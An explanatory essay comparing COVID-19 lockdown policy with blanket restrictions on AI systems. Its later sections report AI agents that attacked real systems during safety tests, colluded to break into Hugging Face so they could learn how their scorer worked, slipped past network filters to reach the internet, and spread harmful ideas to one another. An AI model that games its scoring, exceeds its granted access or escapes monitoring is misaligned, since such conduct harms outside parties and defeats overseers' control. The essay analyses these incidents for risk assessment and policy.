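Slovakia used rapid tests to narrow its lockdown. At the end of October 2020 it offered a test to nearly everyone, and about 3.6 million people, two-thirds of the population, took one in a weekend. Around 1% tested positive and had to isolate with their households. The rest got a certificate that let them go to work and move about, while people who had refused the test had to stay at home. Pavelka and colleagues (2021) found that the share of people testing positive fell by 58% within a week in the counties that ran a second round. Other restrictions were also in force, so the fall wasn't due to testing alone, and cases rose again by December. But the scheme freed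 about 99% of the people tested, because they could show that they probably weren't infected. No government could have done the same in March 2020, because there weren't nearly enough rapid tests.

### Could governments have shielded only the vulnerable?

In October 2020 three academics, Jay Bhattacharya, Sunetra Gupta and Martin Kulldorff, published the Great Barrington Declaration, which proposed "focused protection". People at low risk would go back to school, work and restaurants and build up immunity by catching the virus, while society protected those at high risk. Care homes would rely on staff who had already recovered and would test other staff often. Retired people living at home would have their groceries delivered and meet their families outdoors.

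The case for confining only the old rests on how steeply the risk of death rises with age. Levin and colleagues estimate that an infected 85-year-old is about 1,500 times as likely to die as an infected 25-year-old. A restriction that treats them alike therefore looks wasteful. Confining only the old might be unfair, but that matters only if the plan would have worked.

Within two weeks a group of researchers replied in *The Lancet* with a letter known as the John Snow Memorandum. They called the idea a "dangerous fallacy" and pointed out that in some places the vulnerable made up as much as 30% of the population. Many of them live with younger relatives, depend on carers or have jobs. To see how much a small leak would matter, take Britain's 12 million or so people over 65, and use the fatality rate at 75, which is 4.6%, as a rough average. If the protection failed for one in ten of them,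 the result would be

12 million × 0.1 × 4.6% ≈ 55,000 deaths

and if it failed for three in ten, about 166,000. The plan also makes failure more likely, because it lets the virus spread among the very people who deliver the groceries and work in the care homes.

Britain had tried a version of shielding. From March 2020 the government advised more than two million people in England with certain illnesses to stay at home, and the other UK nations did the same. Snooks and colleagues (2023) found that in Wales 5.9% of shielded people had a known infection, compared with 5.7% of everyone else. Shielded people probably took more tests, so this doesn't prove that shielding was useless. But the result is far from the near-perfect protection the declaration needed, even though everyone else was under restrictions too.

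Another difficulty was that a fast epidemic among people thought to be safe could still have filled hospital beds, since roughly half of the COVID-19 patients in British intensive care in the first wave were 60 or younger. The declaration was also unlucky in its timing, because the first good results from a vaccine trial came five weeks later and Britain approved a vaccine in December. Bhattacharya and his colleagues couldn't have known these dates, but they knew that several vaccines were in large trials.

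Their advice on care homes was much better than the plan as a whole. According to the Office for National Statistics, 19,394 care home residents in England and Wales died of or with COVID-19 between March and mid-June 2020. Until mid-April, English hospitals discharged patients into care homes without testing them, and in 2022 the High Court held that policy unlawful because ministers had not considered the risk from patients without symptoms. Testing those patients would have restricted hardly anyone, and the government could have paid for it with or without a lockdown.

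### What happened in Sweden?

Sweden relied mostly on advice and kept its compulsory rules light. By the end of June 2020 it had recorded more than 500 COVID-19 deaths per million people, compared with about 100 in Denmark, about 60 in Finland and fewer than 50 in Norway. Critics of Sweden's approach usually cite this comparison.

Comparing Sweden with its neighbours gives little support for confining people, though, because the neighbours mostly didn't do it. Denmark and Norway closed schools, bars and borders in mid-March, but neither ordered people to stay at home. Finland closed off the region around Helsinki for less than three weeks. The comparison suggests that early, compulsory closures saved lives and were enough in the Nordic countries. Luck also played some part, because many Stockholm families were skiing in the Alps at the end of February, when the virus was spreading there,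 while the school holidays in Oslo and Copenhagen had fallen a little earlier.

Over a longer period Sweden looks much better. Statistics Sweden calculated that about 4.4% more Swedes than normal died between 2020 and 2022, the lowest figure in the European Union. The ranking depends on the method used to estimate normal deaths, and the World Health Organization's estimates for 2020 and 2021 put Sweden's excess mortality above Norway's and Denmark's, though well below Britain's. Norway, Denmark and Finland had many of their deaths in 2022, after they had reopened with most people vaccinated. Defenders of their approach can say it delayed infections until the disease was much less deadly, while Sweden's defenders can reply that Spain, Italy and Britain confined everyone and still did worse than Sweden.

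Both are right but incomplete, because Sweden had advantages that a government can't create in a week. Many Swedes live alone, many could work from home, and those who fell ill could count on sick pay.

The Swedish government appointed a commission, led by the retired judge Mats Melin, to examine the country's response to the pandemic. In December 2020 the commission found that Sweden had failed to protect its elderly, largely because of long-standing weaknesses in its care services. In October 2021 it called the early response too slow and too weak to stop the virus or even to limit it much. In its final report, in February 2022, it nevertheless judged that relying mainly on advice had been fundamentally right, because it left people more of their freedom. The commissioners thought that Sweden should have temporarily closed some crowded indoor places in March 2020 and quarantined people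 returning from badly hit areas. They weren't convinced that long or repeated lockdowns like those abroad were necessary.

The official criticism of Sweden is mostly that it did too little in the first weeks, but the measures the commissioners wanted were still much milder than England's.

### The British inquiry and the missing week

Baroness Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, published her Module 2 report on government decisions on 20 November 2025. She concluded that a lockdown was unavoidable by 23 March 2020, but that it "might have been shorter or not necessary at all" if the government had introduced lighter measures sooner, when there were fewer cases. The government did not introduce self-isolation for the sick, quarantine for their households and social distancing until 16 March. Given that delay, Hallett thinks it should have imposed the lockdown a week earlier. Modelling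 suggests that this would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July by about 23,000, or 48%.

The figure of 23,000 is an estimate of the deaths an earlier lockdown would have prevented. It doesn't measure what earlier advice to keep apart would have achieved, so we can't conclude from these findings that 23,000 people died because Britain was too slow to try something milder.

The modelling dates from 2021, according to the BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths*. The figure matches one in a 2021 paper by Knock and colleagues at Imperial College London, who fitted a model to England's hospital admissions, deaths and antibody surveys. They estimated that 48,600 people died in the first wave, and that 25,600 would have died if the lockdown had started a week earlier. The second estimate has a 95% range of 15,900 to 38,400, so an earlier lockdown could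 have saved between about 10,000 and 33,000 lives.

An estimate like this takes the fall in transmission around the lockdown and moves it forward by a week. That assumes people would have cut their contacts just as sharply on 16 March, with one less week of alarming news. It also assumes that the order caused the fall. If Simon Wood is right that infections had probably begun to drop before 23 March, an earlier order would have saved fewer lives than estimated.

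The size of the effect is at least plausible. With the starting values in Report 9, infections multiply by about 2.6 in a week, so at that rate locking down a week earlier would prevent around 60% of the deaths. The inquiry's figure of 48% is lower, as we would expect if people were already being careful in the week before the lockdown.

Hallett doesn't claim that an earlier lockdown would have reduced the death toll of the whole pandemic, which the BBC puts at 227,000. Some of the people it saved in the spring might have died in the winter. Dominic Cummings, Boris Johnson's chief adviser at the time, accused the inquiry of "rewriting history" and said that the experts had advised against any serious restrictions. He has a point about the early advice, because Hallett found that government scientists had at first wanted to hold restrictions back until the epidemic was nearer its peak. A minister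 who ordered a lockdown on 16 March would therefore have had to go further than many of the scientists had been recommending, although by 23 March the advice was clear.

Hallett's case is stronger for the autumn, when the threat was no longer a surprise. England had lifted most restrictions on 4 July despite advice that this was high-risk. She found that a "circuit breaker", a short lockdown with a planned end, in late September or early October could have shortened or perhaps avoided the lockdown that began on 5 November. Scotland imposed strict local measures quickly, and Civil Service World reports that Hallett thinks this spared it a nationwide lockdown that autumn. However, the spread of the more transmissible Alpha variant led to a new stay-at-home order for mainland Scotland in January.

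A short lockdown may not be enough. The Welsh government received advice on 5 October to tighten its rules but waited until 23 October to begin a two-week "firebreak". Wales then relaxed its rules too quickly, in Hallett's view, and had the highest age-adjusted death rate of the four nations between August and December. Northern Ireland's ministers chose four weeks when their advisers had asked for six.

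### Auckland's 107 days

New Zealand shows that a strict lockdown can achieve a lot but can also be hard to end. Its first lockdown eliminated the virus within a few months, and most people then lived fairly normally for over a year. When the Delta variant arrived in August 2021, the government locked down the whole country. It lifted the lockdown in most of the country within weeks but kept Auckland under restrictions for 107 days, until 2 December.

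The second phase of the country's Royal Commission of Inquiry into COVID-19 Lessons Learned examined this period. Its report, *Whītiki Aotearoa* (2026), concluded that the decisions in the pandemic were, on the whole, "considered and appropriate", but that the government hadn't adapted early enough to the later variants.

Simeon Brown, the health minister in the government that replaced the one under review, said in *COVID-19 Inquiry released* (Brown, 2026) that restrictions "went too far" and that Auckland stayed in lockdown longer than officials had advised. In July, when the government responded to the inquiry's recommendations, he said restrictions had lasted too long "against public health advice" (LiveNews.co.nz, *Government responds to COVID-19 Inquiry*, 2026).

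The advice Brown has in mind came in September 2021, when Ashley Bloomfield, the Director-General of Health, recommended moving Auckland from the strictest alert level to the next one down. Ministers waited a little longer to do more testing. News reports on the commission's findings differ on the length of the delay. Gabel (2026), in *Ardern responds to criticism from Royal Commission's final report into Covid response*, gives four days, The Spinoff's *Covid-19 inquiry makes final findings on spending, mandates and lockdowns* gives five and 1News' *Final Covid verdict* (2026) gives six. Even six days is under 6% of the lockdown. Ministers also kept checks at the city's boundary over the summer, after officials had said the checks weren't "necessary or practical".

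The larger delay didn't go against advice. The commissioners thought that Auckland's restrictions might have been lighter for four to six weeks in October and November if the government had prepared another strategy. RNZ's *Covid-19 response inquiry finds government's response effective but late, poorly communicated* (2026) summarises this as a lockdown that went on "longer than needed", which is fair but leaves out the commissioners' caution. They wrote that it was "difficult to attribute overall outcomes" to those weeks, and that ministers with better information might have decided much the same. According to extracts in *Covid-19 Inquiry* by Baker, Kvalsvig and colleagues, they also found that the lockdown decisions "closely followed the public health advice", which is roughly the opposite of what Brown's summary suggests.

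Nobody had prepared the alternative because elimination had worked so well. According to the commission's first report, officials spent 2021 carrying out that strategy and didn't plan for its failure. The prime minister hinted on 4 October that the goal had changed, but The Spinoff reports that ministers were reluctant to announce the end of elimination because they feared the public's reaction. When the government decided to let Auckland out of lockdown, the rules that were to replace it weren't ready, so people had to wait for those too.

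New Zealand pursued elimination and spent less time in lockdown than many countries that never attempted it. Over two years, a ban on leaving home that lasts a few weeks may restrict people less than milder rules that the government has to keep bringing back. Elimination is much more feasible for an island that can close its borders than for a country with land borders, such as Belgium.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

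None of the four UK governments had a strategy for leaving the first lockdown when they entered it. On 16 April 2020 ministers in London announced five tests for easing it, including that infections should have fallen to "manageable levels" and that easing the rules wouldn't risk a second peak. They gave no numbers, so people who followed the daily figures couldn't tell whether the tests were close to being met.

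The February 2021 plan for lifting restrictions was better. It set out four steps, each with an earliest date and at least five weeks apart, so that the effects of one step would show before the next began. When Delta spread, ministers postponed the last step by four weeks, which was a burden but gave them time to vaccinate more people. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry credits the four governments for how they managed this exit.

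New Zealand had a clear system of four alert levels from the start, which the commission's first report called "world-leading", according to RNZ (2024). In October 2021 the government announced that the Delta lockdown would give way to new rules once 90% of eligible people in each health district were fully vaccinated. Anyone could check this condition, and it gave people a reason to get vaccinated, but no Aucklander could meet it alone. Someone fully vaccinated in September was still waiting in November for strangers to get their doses. Ministers moved the whole country to the new system on 2 December without waiting for every district to reach 90%.

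Better information about who was infected would have helped. Officials had insisted on laboratory tests because elimination needed very accurate ones, and they were slow to approve rapid tests or let firms import their own. Baker and colleagues quote the commissioners' finding that in late 2021 and 2022 some people couldn't easily get a reliable test to help them decide whether to isolate or go back to work.

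Ministers also need someone else to make them reconsider restrictions. England's regulations required a review every 21 days, but the minister who had made the rules did the review. The New Zealand commissioners want either a legal duty to report regularly to Parliament on whether the strategy is still appropriate, or an independent board to examine it. They recommend telling the public from the first day that any elimination strategy is temporary. In the Science Media Centre's *Covid inquiry phase two*, the modeller Michael Plank, who advised the government during the pandemic, says lockdowns should have "clear criteria for being ended". Hallett also recommends time limits on emergency powers and regular reports on their use.

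The New Zealand government says it accepts all 63 of the commission's recommendations "in some form". It has promised that in a future pandemic it will publish the advice behind any major decision on individual rights within five working days. According to 1News, the press reported at the time that ministers had kept Auckland locked down for longer than Bloomfield recommended. The new rule would have required the government to publish his advice too. But the government won't pass the separate pandemic law the commissioners wanted. It will instead review the Health Act of 1956, which the Otago Daily Times' *Politics and pandemic planning* expects to take some years. It also won't require public agencies to report each year on how well prepared they are, so if testing and contact tracing fall short again, people may not find out until the next lockdown begins.

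## Are AI systems low-risk individuals in the way most people were?

Almost everyone under lockdown was harmless, and the argument for confining them was based on what they might do together. A blanket restriction on AI systems would need the same kind of argument only if most AI systems are harmless too, and whether they are depends on what counts as one system.

### What is the individual?

A developer trains a language model once, producing its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine how the model responds to text. The developer can then run many copies of those weights at the same time. Many copies now work as agents, meaning that software lets them act over many steps, for example by running code or sending messages. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task.

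"An AI system" could therefore mean a model, a running copy or a single run. Lockdowns didn't have this ambiguity, because the individual being restricted was clearly the person and not, for example, a single trip to the shops.

Whether AI systems are low-risk individuals can depend on whether we count each run or the whole model as an individual. Suppose a model does serious harm in 100 of a million runs. If each run is an individual, 9,999 in every 10,000 are harmless, but if the model is the individual, there is only one, and it has done serious harm 100 times.

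The boundaries of a running copy are also blurred, unlike those of a person under lockdown. An agent can save notes before its working memory is wiped and read them in a later session, so one copy may last for many sessions. Several copies may also act as one. In July 2026, hundreds of agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, suggest that those agents may have treated the whole swarm as their identity, in which case an agent that gave up its own score for the group wasn't helping anyone else. They make clear that this is speculation.

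A single run of a model is probably the closest thing to a person under lockdown for the purpose of counting, because it is the smallest unit that someone can stop without stopping the others. The model matters more for finding causes, since all its runs use the same weights.

### How often do agents misbehave?

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that some of its own tests had gone wrong. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, researchers ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

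METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published the fullest independent account of the Hugging Face attack, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those took part in the attack, apparently to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. These numbers are approximate because the investigators had too many long transcripts to read themselves and relied heavily on AI tools that often made mistakes.

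The rate of misbehaviour depends a great deal on which runs go into the denominator:

| Runs counted | Misbehaved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, all seven models | 10 of 122 | 8% |
| AISI, Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 21% |
| AISI, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 3% |
| AISI, the other five models | 0 of 44 | 0% |
| Hugging Face, agents that exchanged messages | about 700 of 1,200 | 58% |
| Hugging Face, all agents launched | about 700 of tens of thousands | roughly 1% to 4% |

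The 58% is the least useful of these figures. Agents usually found the message board because they were already looking for a way to cheat, so they were not a representative sample. The figure may also be too low for agents who used the board. By the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of those then using it had joined the attack, and many of the 500 that didn't join may have stopped running before it began.

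The zero in the fourth row is also weak evidence. If those five models misbehaved in 5% of runs on average, there would still be about a one in ten chance of seeing no incidents in 44 runs.

Even 3% is far above the 1 in 500 chance of infection used earlier for a random resident of Leeds. If these rates held in ordinary use, AI agents would not be low-risk individuals.

### What test conditions do to the rates

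The conditions of AISI's tests probably don't hold in ordinary use. To find out the most these models could do, AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. It also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone. In a number of runs, a setup mistake made the challenge appear to have no legitimate solution. METR found something similar at OpenAI, where the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task by accident.

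Safety testers deliberately look for the worst behaviour, so the rates they measure will overstate the risk even more than early fatality rates for a new disease do. Suppose 1 ordinary task in 1,000 is impossible, and agents misbehave in a tenth of those and never otherwise. An agent would then misbehave in 1 ordinary run in 10,000, but a tester who set only impossible tasks would measure a rate of 10%.

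AISI also saw this behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly, so impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. Tests can also make a model look safer than it would be in real use, because it may behave better when it detects a test. But an agent that thinks the scenario is fictional may do things it wouldn't do otherwise. AISI hasn't settled how far its agents believed the situation was real, and says it can't yet estimate how likely the behaviour it saw is elsewhere.

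Nobody has a good estimate of the rate of bad runs in ordinary use. It could well be 1 in 10,000 or lower, which would make a single run safer than a single person in March 2020. But a person makes a few trips a day, while a company that completes a million runs a day would have 100 bad ones daily at a rate of 1 in 10,000.

### Can anyone test a run before it starts?

A person leaving home during lockdown either carried the virus or didn't, and a good test could have detected it. Whether an AI agent's run will go wrong isn't settled at the start, because it depends on both the model and what the agent encounters along the way, including whether its task turns out to be impossible.

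Even in theory, no inspection method can correctly judge the safety of every AI agent. *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. To predict whether the agent is safe, an inspector has to predict whether the harmless program will finish, and computer scientists have known since the 1930s that no method can do this for every program.

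The proof rules out only a single method that works for every agent, which is less than the title suggests. A method that fails on specially built cases might still work on nearly all real ones, and rapid tests for COVID-19 were useful although they missed some infections. An inspector could also still show that one particular agent is safe. If the agent has limited memory and time, as every real agent does, the question can be answered in principle, though doing so may take an impractical amount of computing.

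### When failures share a cause

An average rate also leaves out whether the bad runs come one at a time or all together. Suppose that a company carries out 30,000 runs. In one case, each run has its own independent 1 in 10,000 chance of doing harm. The expected number of harmful runs is

30,000 × 1/10,000 = 3

and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 95%

In the other case, all the runs share one flaw, and there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that something sets it off in all of them at once. The expected number of harmful runs is again 3, but that averages 9,999 cases in which nothing happens and one in which all 30,000 runs do harm.

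| | Independent risks | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harmful runs | 3 | 3 |
| Chance of at least one | about 95% | 0.01% |
| Chance of more than 100 | practically zero | 0.01% |
| Average over the worst 1% of outcomes | about 8.5 | 300 |

The two cases call for different precautions. If its agents' risks are independent, a company will see harm almost at once, and can learn from it and budget for it. The company will probably see no harm from a shared flaw, and may conclude that its agents are safe.

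That conclusion would be a mistake, because a clean record is much weaker evidence when the risk is shared. If the risks were independent at 1 in 10,000, there would be only a 5% chance of 30,000 runs without harm, so a clean record is decent evidence that the true rate is lower. With the shared flaw, a clean record is 99.99% likely, so it is almost no evidence about whether the flaw is there.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists in the US Federal Reserve system writing in a personal capacity, divide the harm from each agent into a part due to its own luck and a part due to a common shock that hits every agent built on the same model. Their examples of a common shock are a bad update and a malicious instruction that works on every copy. Increasing the number of agents averages out the harm due to luck but not the harm due to the common shock.

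They measure this with expected shortfall, which is the average over the worst outcomes and appears in the last row of the table. If the common shock has probability p and does harm M to each agent on average, then over the worst 1% of outcomes it adds

M × p ÷ 0.01

to the average harm per agent, provided that p is no more than 1%. With p at 1 in 10,000 and M at one harmful run, that is 0.01 per run, or 300 in 30,000. The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula. If the company increases its runs tenfold, to 300,000, the last row of the table becomes about 46 for independent risks and 3,000 for the shared flaw. Running more copies of the same model therefore spreads the first risk more thinly but not the second.

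The theorem shows what follows if there is a common shock, but not how likely one is. Nagaraj and Lee say that all their numbers are illustrative and that nobody yet knows how to estimate the real ones. They also suggest that failures among agents on one model are almost perfectly correlated, which is hard to reconcile with AISI's results. Nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs went wrong, although all of them were on the same kind of challenge. A model's output is partly random, and a small difference in an early step can make two runs diverge.

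Copies of one model therefore don't fit either column exactly. Their everyday failures look like independent failures that come from a shared tendency. The right-hand column fits best when the same trigger reaches every copy at about the same time.

People also shared a weakness in 2020, since hardly anyone was immune to the new virus. But the virus spread from person to person, which took months and gave governments some warning. A faulty update could reach every copy of a model within an hour.

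### Does harmful behaviour spread from agent to agent?

A flaw shared by copies of an AI system can cause harm even if the copies never interact. The situation is more like an epidemic if one agent can also pass its bad behaviour to another. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mind Viruses*, using ideas that came with an instruction for any agent that adopted them to pass them on. Some were harmless, such as a deep love of whales. Others called for AI systems to dominate humans or included instructions to delete files.

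In one experiment, six agents shared a coding project, and the researchers planted the idea in one of them. They counted another agent as infected if its notes clearly promoted the idea by the end. In the other experiment, an infected agent exchanged messages with a clean one, and the researchers then wiped both agents' working memory, leaving only their saved files. Newly infected agents then met other clean agents, and in some tests this chain continued for up to ten rounds.

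The idea will tend to spread exponentially if each infected agent meets more than 1 ÷ p others, where p is the share of meetings in which it passes the idea on. This is the same condition as R exceeding 1 in an epidemic, but with meetings between agents instead of people. In the chain, agents that had copied an action of this sort into their standing instructions passed it on 55% of the time, so two meetings each would be enough. Agents that had saved it only in an ordinary file passed it on 17% of the time, so they would need about six.

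Nagaraj and Lee derive the same threshold from the theory of random networks. If each infected agent would infect two others on average, a large outbreak reaches about 80% of the agents. Dividing the agents into ten groups that can't communicate would limit the outbreak to about 8% of them, as long as it starts in only one group.

Papadopoulos and colleagues got their high rates with ideas they had optimized to spread. They had a language model rewrite each idea over several generations and kept the versions that spread best. Even so, the harmful ideas generally spread less well than the harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely immune to the instructions to take an action, while GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer. Ideologies also tended to fade as each agent put them into its own words, and agents with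 work to do often got distracted and didn't pass anything on.

On a simulated social network, the same methods failed to produce an idea that spread. The researchers got an idea to spread moderately there only by combining it with a conventional computer virus. They also looked at Moltbook, a real social network for AI agents, and found several attempts to spread such ideas but no sign of a very successful one.

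A short warning in an agent's instructions made it almost totally immune to the idea, and some warned agents talked infected ones out of it. A developer could add such a warning to every copy in an afternoon, whereas in March 2020 a vaccine was most of a year away. But the experiments were artificial, since most of the agents had little to do and could rewrite their own instructions. An attacker with better methods might also get past the warning. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk real but currently limited, which seems fair for ideas that spread by persuasion alone.

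### What happened in the real incidents?

The Hugging Face agents influenced each other. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the board. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of the 30 agents METR sampled at random had received work traceable to that agent. The agents also achieved things together that none could have achieved alone.

We can't estimate R from the board's growth, though, because many of the later agents arrived when OpenAI started new batches on 10 and 11 July. Agents with impossible tasks were also trying to cheat before they found each other, so the tasks themselves caused much of what looks like infection. Communication seems to have turned many separate attempts at cheating into one large attack. Contact was more indirect in AISI's tests, where one agent left accounts and instructions in public places, and later agents found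 and used them.

Cooperation of this kind can make a group dangerous even if no member is. Franco and Gershenson argue that this can happen even when each agent is provably safe on its own. For example, suppose one agent can read a company's secrets but can't send messages outside the company, and another can send those messages but can't read the secrets. Neither can leak the secrets alone, but they can if the first passes them to the second. Infection is different, because an infected person can do harm by herself and two uninfected people can't produce a virus by meeting.

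Copies of one model might also cooperate more readily than strangers. In experiments by Cassel and colleagues, two of the five models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, showed more concern for agents from their own model family than for other agents, while Grok 4.3 showed less. Nobody has yet shown that such concern leads agents to collude.

### Lockdown or recall?

Most cars recalled for a faulty airbag would never have hurt anyone. A recall is a blanket restriction, like a lockdown, but it applies only to cars that share a known defect and ends for each owner when a mechanic replaces the part.

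By AISI's numbers, stopping only Mythos 5 would have prevented 9 of the 10 bad runs and 34 harmless ones. Stopping all seven models would also have prevented the tenth bad run, along with another 78 harmless ones. AISI did stop everything when it discovered the problem, which was sensible for the first hour because nobody yet knew which model was responsible.

Restricting AI systems is most like a product recall when the danger comes from a flaw in the weights. Every copy has the flaw, so a clean record doesn't give a copy a good claim to an exemption, whereas the woman in Leeds could truthfully say she was probably not infected. If the danger comes from contact between agents that nobody can tell apart, a lockdown is the better comparison, and cutting the connections between them could work even if every copy kept running.

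Withdrawing a single model might not be enough, because the Hugging Face attack involved more than one OpenAI model and AISI saw misbehaviour in models from two developers. A recall also requires somebody to find the defect. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Until it is finished, a developer that withdraws a model is much like a government in the first weeks of a lockdown, restricting everything because it can't yet say what is wrong.

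A model's repair is also harder to check than a car's, because retraining can change other behavior, while replacing an airbag leaves the rest of the car as it was. Nagaraj and Lee recommend retesting agents whenever their underlying model changes, because evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one.

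## What would justify a blanket restriction on AI systems?

A lockdown partly protects the people it confines, whereas a pause on AI systems mostly protects outsiders, such as the companies that escaped agents have attacked. The burden of a pause can fall on the developer, its customers or, if AI systems have interests, the systems themselves. A restriction that makes a rich company lose eleven days of research needs much less justification than one that takes away a tool a hospital relies on. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped whole classes of work without first finding out which systems or tasks in those classes were dangerous.

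### What did the two companies pause?

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. An environment is a task together with its setting and scoring, and a model can learn to cheat from a badly built one.

Anthropic's first pause came months before it learned that its models had broken into real computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company was building environments faster than it could check them, so in April it froze all changes to them for about a month. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. They reinstated the flagged environments only after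 the problems were fixed.

After the break-ins came to light in July, Anthropic stopped outside testers' cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, although it had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). During the pause, it built a program that detects when an agent is trying to escape a test, blocks the action and ends the task. By 31 August the evaluations and most of the training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a person to review them or for a better version of the program.

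In response to the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped its researchers from running its most advanced models on any work that could execute code or reach the internet. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), it then assessed each job before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

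OpenAI's broadest pause followed an escape in September. It had asked an agent in training to find information about a particular person, using clues in a blog post. The agent was meant to search only a stored copy of the web. When the search tool returned irrelevant results, the agent wrote code to query other search engines. That failed, but it then found a gap in the network's filters and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the India.com article *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*. (Inference means running a model, and tool use means letting it act, for example by executing code.) The pause was to last until OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further by attacking it.

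The pause ended on 1 October, after 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI had set teams of agents to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, which let them reach the live internet and communicate with agents that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI fixed these problems before it resumed training, and barred the models in training from the internet. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the original escape to 2 September, but other reports say 20 September, which fits the length of the pause.

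### Who bore the burden?

So far developers have borne most of the burden. OpenAI says that meeting its new security standards has caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Its expanded monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed for the work it covers. Customers seem to have lost little. The activities that resumed on 1 October were training and *internal* use, which suggests that customers kept their access throughout. They may wait longer for better models, but few people notice that kind of delay.

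Other restrictions would distribute the burden differently. The last column of this table assumes that AI systems have interests, which is disputed.

| Restriction | Developers | Users | The systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt training | Lose time and money | Wait longer for new models | Might be spared harm, if training harms them |
| Withdraw a released model | Lose sales | Lose a tool they use | Copies stop running |
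| Suspend agents at work | Lose sales and trust | Have their work interrupted | Lose activity, but can resume if their state is saved |
| Delete a model | Lose what they spent on it | Lose the tool for good | Cease to exist |

A halt to training is the mildest of these for the public, and might even benefit the systems. A government that ordered the second or third would need a reason it could give to a small firm that depended on the model, much as it owed one to the restaurants it closed in 2020.

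### An "AI lockdown"

In informal online discussions, some people who want a halt to AI development have compared it to lockdown. They argue that in early 2020 governments couldn't tell who was infected, so it was rational to restrict everyone until they had tests and contact tracing. Similarly, they say, researchers can't yet tell which advanced AI systems will be dangerous or which safety methods work, so it is rational to stop building more advanced systems until they can. A halt would be expensive, as lockdowns were, but it might prevent something much worse than COVID-19.

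There is good evidence that developers can't yet pick out the dangerous systems. In a later assessment of its models' break-ins, Anthropic admits that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". But a lockdown on AI systems would be harder to end than the COVID-19 lockdowns. In March 2020 governments already had a test for the virus and needed more supplies of it. Nobody has a test that shows how a model will behave in new situations, and nobody knows how long it would take to develop one, so a lockdown that lasts until then might go on for decades.

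A halt to training is also a different kind of restriction from a lockdown. If developers stopped training new models, the existing ones would keep working, including any dangerous ones. That is more like Newfoundland's ban on visitors, which kept possible carriers out but left everyone already inside free to mix. A halt to training makes sense if the main danger lies in future models, but it would do nothing about most agents that are already running, like those in the incidents of 2026.

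The argument from sacrifice is even weaker. Societies gave up a lot for lockdowns, but that doesn't show the lockdowns were worth it, and rough estimates disagree on whether the benefits of Britain's first stay-at-home order outweighed its harms.

In 2026, supporters and opponents of a pause argued informally online about whether to have one soon or save it for later. Those who would wait said the public will tolerate only so much pausing. If developers stop now and no disaster follows, people may conclude the danger was imaginary and refuse a second pause. Others replied that nobody can stop an industry at the last possible moment, and that a first pause would build the institutions needed for a second.

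Lockdowns give mixed support to the claim that a first pause makes the next one easier. Governments learned a lot about running them, but opposition also had time to organise, and it is far from clear that people would comply as readily again. One reply in the online debate was that a halt to AI research would hardly disturb most people's lives, so it should provoke less resentment. The pauses of 2026 support this, but they were short, and a ban on tools that millions of people use at work would be more disruptive.

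In the online debate, sceptics also argued that an agency created to prevent disasters would never lift a pause, because it gets blamed for any accident and gets no credit for the benefits it allows. They gave nuclear power as their example. Some supporters accepted that the conditions for lifting a pause need to be agreed in advance.

Anthropic's April freeze is a small example of how this can work. It covered every environment because nobody knew which were faulty. Staff used the time to check them, and Anthropic then restricted only the ones that had failed. Some evidence suggests they were checking for the right thing. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that were open to cheating, and in simulations that model tended to break out of its test and attack other systems. The company's released models didn't do so to the same degree. Anthropic doesn't think bad environments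 are the only cause of such behaviour, and its reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed a warning as a false alarm. Still, the freeze relied on a check that staff could finish in about a month, and the proposed halt to all development has no such check.

### What if the systems have interests?

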